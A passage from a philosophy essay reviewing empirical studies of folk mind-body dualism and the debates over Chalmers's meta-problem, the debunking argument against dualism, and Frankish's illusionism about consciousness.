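| love him? | Mental | 59 |

At least 48 percent must have thought that the grandmother could love Bill without a functioning brain, which sounds like dualism. But 39 percent answered no to all six questions, and this was the most common response in 19 of the 24 countries. Religious people answered yes more often. Of those who rejected an afterlife, only about 23 percent answered yes to any question, far fewer than Bering's result would suggest. Participants also chose among pictures of two circles that overlapped to different degrees, to show how separate they thought mind and body were. Their choice didn't predict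 how differently they treated the grandmother's mental and bodily states, so the questions may not measure dualism very well.

In *Minds, bodies, spirits, and gods* (2021), Barlev and Shtulman argued against Bloom that people have to learn dualism from their culture. Shtulman reviews the evidence in *Religion as a Testing Ground for Cognitive Science* (2022). Young children say that a dead person's mind stops working just as the body does. They are as likely to say that God eats and grows as that God thinks and talks. Their idea of God becomes more abstract as they get older, the opposite of what Bloom's theory predicts. Adults also differ by culture. Finns attributed to God 22 percent of the bodily properties they were asked about, Americans 35 percent, and Hindus in India 60 percent.

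This is good evidence that belief in bodiless minds is partly learned, but someone can picture God with a body and still think a mind is more than a body. Other experiments fit Bloom's view better. In one, 180 Canadian children and 80 children and adults from a remote Fijian community watched ambiguous animations in which a character might have switched bodies. People saw a switch 10 to 70 percent of the time, depending on cues such as whether the bodies had eyes. Fijians with less Western schooling saw it more often, so the idea doesn't come only from the West. But people can follow a story about switching bodies without believing it could happen.

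Chalmers (2018) points out in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* that most of this research is about whether a self could change bodies or outlive one, and little of it is about experience. A property dualist who thinks that experience ends at death would answer no to every question about Bill's grandmother. *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Non-physical Nature of Consciousness* (2025) is more relevant because its survey used the same questions for consciousness and digestion. People generally treated digestion as physical but were divided about consciousness, and those who believed more strongly in an immortal soul gave less physicalist answers.

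The concept of consciousness may not be universal either. *What if 'consciousness' isn't real?* (Bayne, 2026) cites the philosopher Kathleen Wilkes, who argued that ancient Greek, Mandarin, Croatian and English before the seventeenth century had no word for consciousness in the sense of what experience feels like. Bayne adds that the lack of a word doesn't by itself show that consciousness isn't real, since those languages had no word for quarks either.

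### Thoughts and sensations

The psychologist Iris Berent thinks that Bloom was right about the tendency but that it competes with others. *How to tell a dualist?* describes her experiments, in which participants imagined an exact replica of someone's body and judged which of the person's traits it would have. They thought the replica was less likely to have the person's thoughts, such as knowing good from bad, than the person's sensations, actions and emotions. When they judged which traits would survive in an afterlife, thoughts were not at the same disadvantage. Berent concludes that people see thoughts as less tied to the body than the other traits.

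Berent explains the less dualist answers by a competing belief that a person's essence is innate and lies in the body. This may be true, but it makes her theory harder to refute, because she can attribute any physicalist answer to the competing belief. In *Non-suicidal self-injury is linked to mind-body intuitions*, an exploratory study using similar tasks, people on average thought a person's mental traits were more likely to appear in the replica than to survive the body's destruction, which isn't what a convinced dualist would say. Northeastern University's *Research shows idea that mind and body are separate is natural* (2022) reports another of her findings, that people with autism are more likely to see mind and body as one. Berent takes this as evidence that the more common dualist view isn't just a product of culture.

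Berent also applies her theory to philosophers' thought experiments. In *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology*, people who thought that seeing colour would transform Mary, Jackson's colour scientist, also tended to think that a replica would share a person's sensations and emotions. Berent suggests that Mary seems to gain something because people think of seeing red as a change in her body, and that zombies seem possible because people think of the mind as separate from the body. She admits in *Consciousness isn’t “hard”* that the zombie case alone produces a stalemate, since zombies might also seem conceivable because consciousness really is nonphysical.

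Her results raise a problem for anyone who cites common sense in favour of modern dualism. Her participants treated thoughts as the least bodily part of the mind, much as Descartes did. Chalmers takes nearly the opposite view, that thinking is fairly easy to explain physically and sensation is hard to explain. If she is right, ordinary intuition supports an older form of dualism than the one most dualists now defend.

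### The meta-problem

The hard problem, as Chalmers calls it, is to explain why brain processes come with experience at all. The meta-problem is to explain why people think there is a hard problem, including why they say that experience seems more than physical. The explanation must not mention consciousness. Saying that people notice that their experiences are nonphysical, for example, would assume that they are.

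Even an interactionist can look for such an explanation. If a nonphysical mind affected the brain by carrying out some computation, we could explain what people say by describing the computation, without saying what carries it out.

One idea is that any intelligent system needs a simplified model of its own states, and that this model makes those states look mysterious. Chalmers thinks this is probably part of the answer, but it can't be all of it, because we also keep track of our own beliefs, and nobody finds it mysterious that they believe Canberra is in Australia. A second idea, the phenomenal concept strategy, traces the intuition to a gap between the concepts we use for experiences and those we use for physical things. But if recognising an experience is like recognising a kind of cactus, as Loar suggested, it is unclear why experiences seem nonphysical and cactuses don't. Papineau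 calls the conceptual-gap account highly implausible in his *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* (2019). Mazor (2025), in *Mind-body dualism as social signaling*, looks for an explanation in the social role of these intuitions. None of these proposals has won general acceptance.

### The debunking argument

If every report of a flying saucer over a town came from people who had seen a weather balloon, they would have made the same reports whether or not there was a saucer, so the reports would be no evidence of one. The same reasoning applies to dualism:

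1. People would judge that experience is more than physical whether or not it was.
2. If people would make a judgement whether or not it was true, the fact that they make it is no evidence that it is true.
3. So the fact that people judge experience to be more than physical is no evidence for dualism.

The argument removes one reason for believing dualism, but it doesn't show that dualism is false. Premise 2 follows from the idea that evidence favours a theory only if the evidence is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. Premise 1 needs more support. A full solution to the meta-problem might provide it, but nobody has one yet, so for now the premise rests mainly on causal closure. If what people say about experience has a complete physical cause, they would say it even if there were nothing nonphysical to talk about.

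Interactionists can therefore reject premise 1. If a nonphysical mind helps to cause the judgement, people might not have made the judgement without it. Epiphenomenalists can't give this reply, since they accept that a zombie would say the same things.

Another reply is that the case for dualism rests on arguments, not on how many people find it obvious. A physical explanation of why a mathematician accepts a proof doesn't make the proof bad, because other people can check the steps. This is fair, but the zombie argument depends on the judgement that zombies are conceivable, which is one of the judgements that a solution to the meta-problem must explain.

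Chalmers replies that an explanation of our beliefs about consciousness might never mention experience and still describe something that experience does. A physicist could explain why someone believes there is a table in the room by describing particles and light, without mentioning a table. The belief is still well founded, because the particles make up the table. Chalmers favours a view on which consciousness itself carries out the processes that make us talk about it. He admits that some discomfort remains, because if something else could have carried out the same processes, it seems lucky that consciousness does, and that what we say about it is true.

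### Does the argument prove too much?

Dualists can also object that the argument would undermine much more than dualism. Suppose a man with a toothache judges that he is in pain. That judgement presumably has a physical explanation too. If the explanation shows that he would have made the judgement whether or not he felt anything, then it is no evidence that he feels pain, and none of us has good reason to think that we are conscious. Almost nobody accepts that conclusion, so the argument must contain a mistake.

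Physicalists who believe in experience have a good answer. If the man's pain is a brain process that causes him to judge that he is in pain, he would not have made that judgement without the pain. The same process might also give him the false impression that his pain is more than physical. A physicalist can therefore debunk that impression without debunking his judgement that he is in pain.

The objection is more awkward for dualists who raise it. If they accept causal closure, they face the epiphenomenalist's problem of explaining how anyone knows about their own pain, and they need an answer such as Chalmers's appeal to direct acquaintance.

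### Illusionism

Some physicalists, called illusionists, think that experience as dualists describe it only seems to exist. Daniel Dennett compared consciousness to the icons on a computer screen. Dragging a picture of a page to a picture of a bin deletes a document, though there is no page or bin inside the machine. Dennett thought that introspection likewise gives us a simplified and partly fictional picture of what our brains are doing. He stressed that the comparison is limited, because there is no inner user looking at a screen.

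Frankish (2016) named the view in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*. He accepts that people see, taste and feel pain, but denies that these states have phenomenal properties, the qualities that are supposed to make up what an experience is like. On his view, the states have ordinary physical properties that introspection misrepresents as phenomenal ones. He borrows a comparison from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, who likens introspecting on the brain to viewing an ungainly object built by Richard Gregory. From exactly the right angle, the object looks like a Penrose triangle, a figure that can't exist in three dimensions.

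Frankish distinguishes his view from weak illusionism, which holds that experiences really do have felt qualities but only seem to be private or impossible to describe. Chalmers agrees with him that the weak view doesn't remove the hard problem, since we would still have to explain why there is any feeling at all. Chalmers has said that he would be an illusionist if he were a physicalist. In *What is at Stake in Illusionism?*, James Tartaglia also agrees that physicalism leads to illusionism, but he rejects physicalism, partly because he thinks the two together leave our judgements about consciousness without any rational basis.

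Frankish's main argument is that when something resists physical explanation and can be observed from only one point of view, the simplest explanation is usually that it is an illusion. When a performer seems to bend spoons with his mind, we look for the trick before we revise physics. But we can examine the spoon and the performer from other angles, whereas introspection is the only direct access anyone has to how a pain feels. Frankish thinks this supports his argument, because it means we can't check whether introspection is accurate.

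### Is seeming already an experience?

The obvious objection is that an illusion is itself an experience. A stick in water can look bent without being bent, but the viewer still has the experience of seeing it as bent. John Searle argued that consciousness is different from the stick because if it seems to me that I am having an experience, then I am having one.

Frankish replies that this depends on what "seems" means. If it means having an experience with a certain feel, then Searle is right. Illusionists use it to mean that the brain represents the person as having such an experience, and that this leads the person to believe it, report it and react to it. The representation doesn't have to have the feel itself, just as the word "green" doesn't have to be printed in green ink.

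Most people's belief that they see their whole field of vision in detail is a modest example of such an illusion, since they often miss large changes in it. They may simply judge, wrongly, that the detail is there, without having a special experience of detail at the edges. Chalmers uses this example himself, and concedes that illusionism is coherent. Extending the example to all experience is a much larger step, and Frankish still has to explain how a brain could represent qualities that nothing has ever had. He suggests that we combine a general idea of a simple inner quality with an ability to recognise particular brain states, much as a believer at a séance might point at some cheesecloth and say "that kind of ectoplasm".

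Chalmers rejects illusionism for a simpler reason:

1. People sometimes feel pain.
2. If illusionism is true, nobody feels pain.
3. So illusionism is false.

An illusionist could say that people do feel pain, in the sense that their brains register damage and make them want it to stop. Chalmers answers that this isn't what "feel" ordinarily means. If the illusionist says that the premise that people feel pain begs the question, Chalmers replies that it is more obvious than any philosophical theory. The illusionist can accept that it is obvious, and add that illusionism predicts people will find it obvious. But Chalmers's evidence is that people feel pain, not that they find this obvious.

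The dispute then depends on what a theory of consciousness has to explain. For Chalmers, the feeling of pain is one of the facts to be explained. For Frankish, the facts are that people have certain brain states and are strongly inclined to describe them in a certain way, and in *Not Disillusioned* he insists that it is an open question whether the feeling is real. He also challenges Chalmers's certainty. Even if we are directly acquainted with our pains, he argues, we have to represent them in order to think or talk about them, and representations can be wrong, so acquaintance could not make anything we say about our pains certain. This seems to me the illusionist's best point, but it shows only that we could be mistaken, not that nobody has ever felt anything.

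In *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, White doubts that solving the meta-problem would help. Each of the main positions can explain in its own way why people say what they do about experience, and he thinks we can't choose between these explanations without first taking a side. He may be right about the choice between illusionism and other kinds of physicalism. But if neuroscientists traced the judgement that experience is nonphysical back to its causes and found no gap in the chain of physical causes, interactionists would lose their reason for rejecting premise 1 of the debunking argument.
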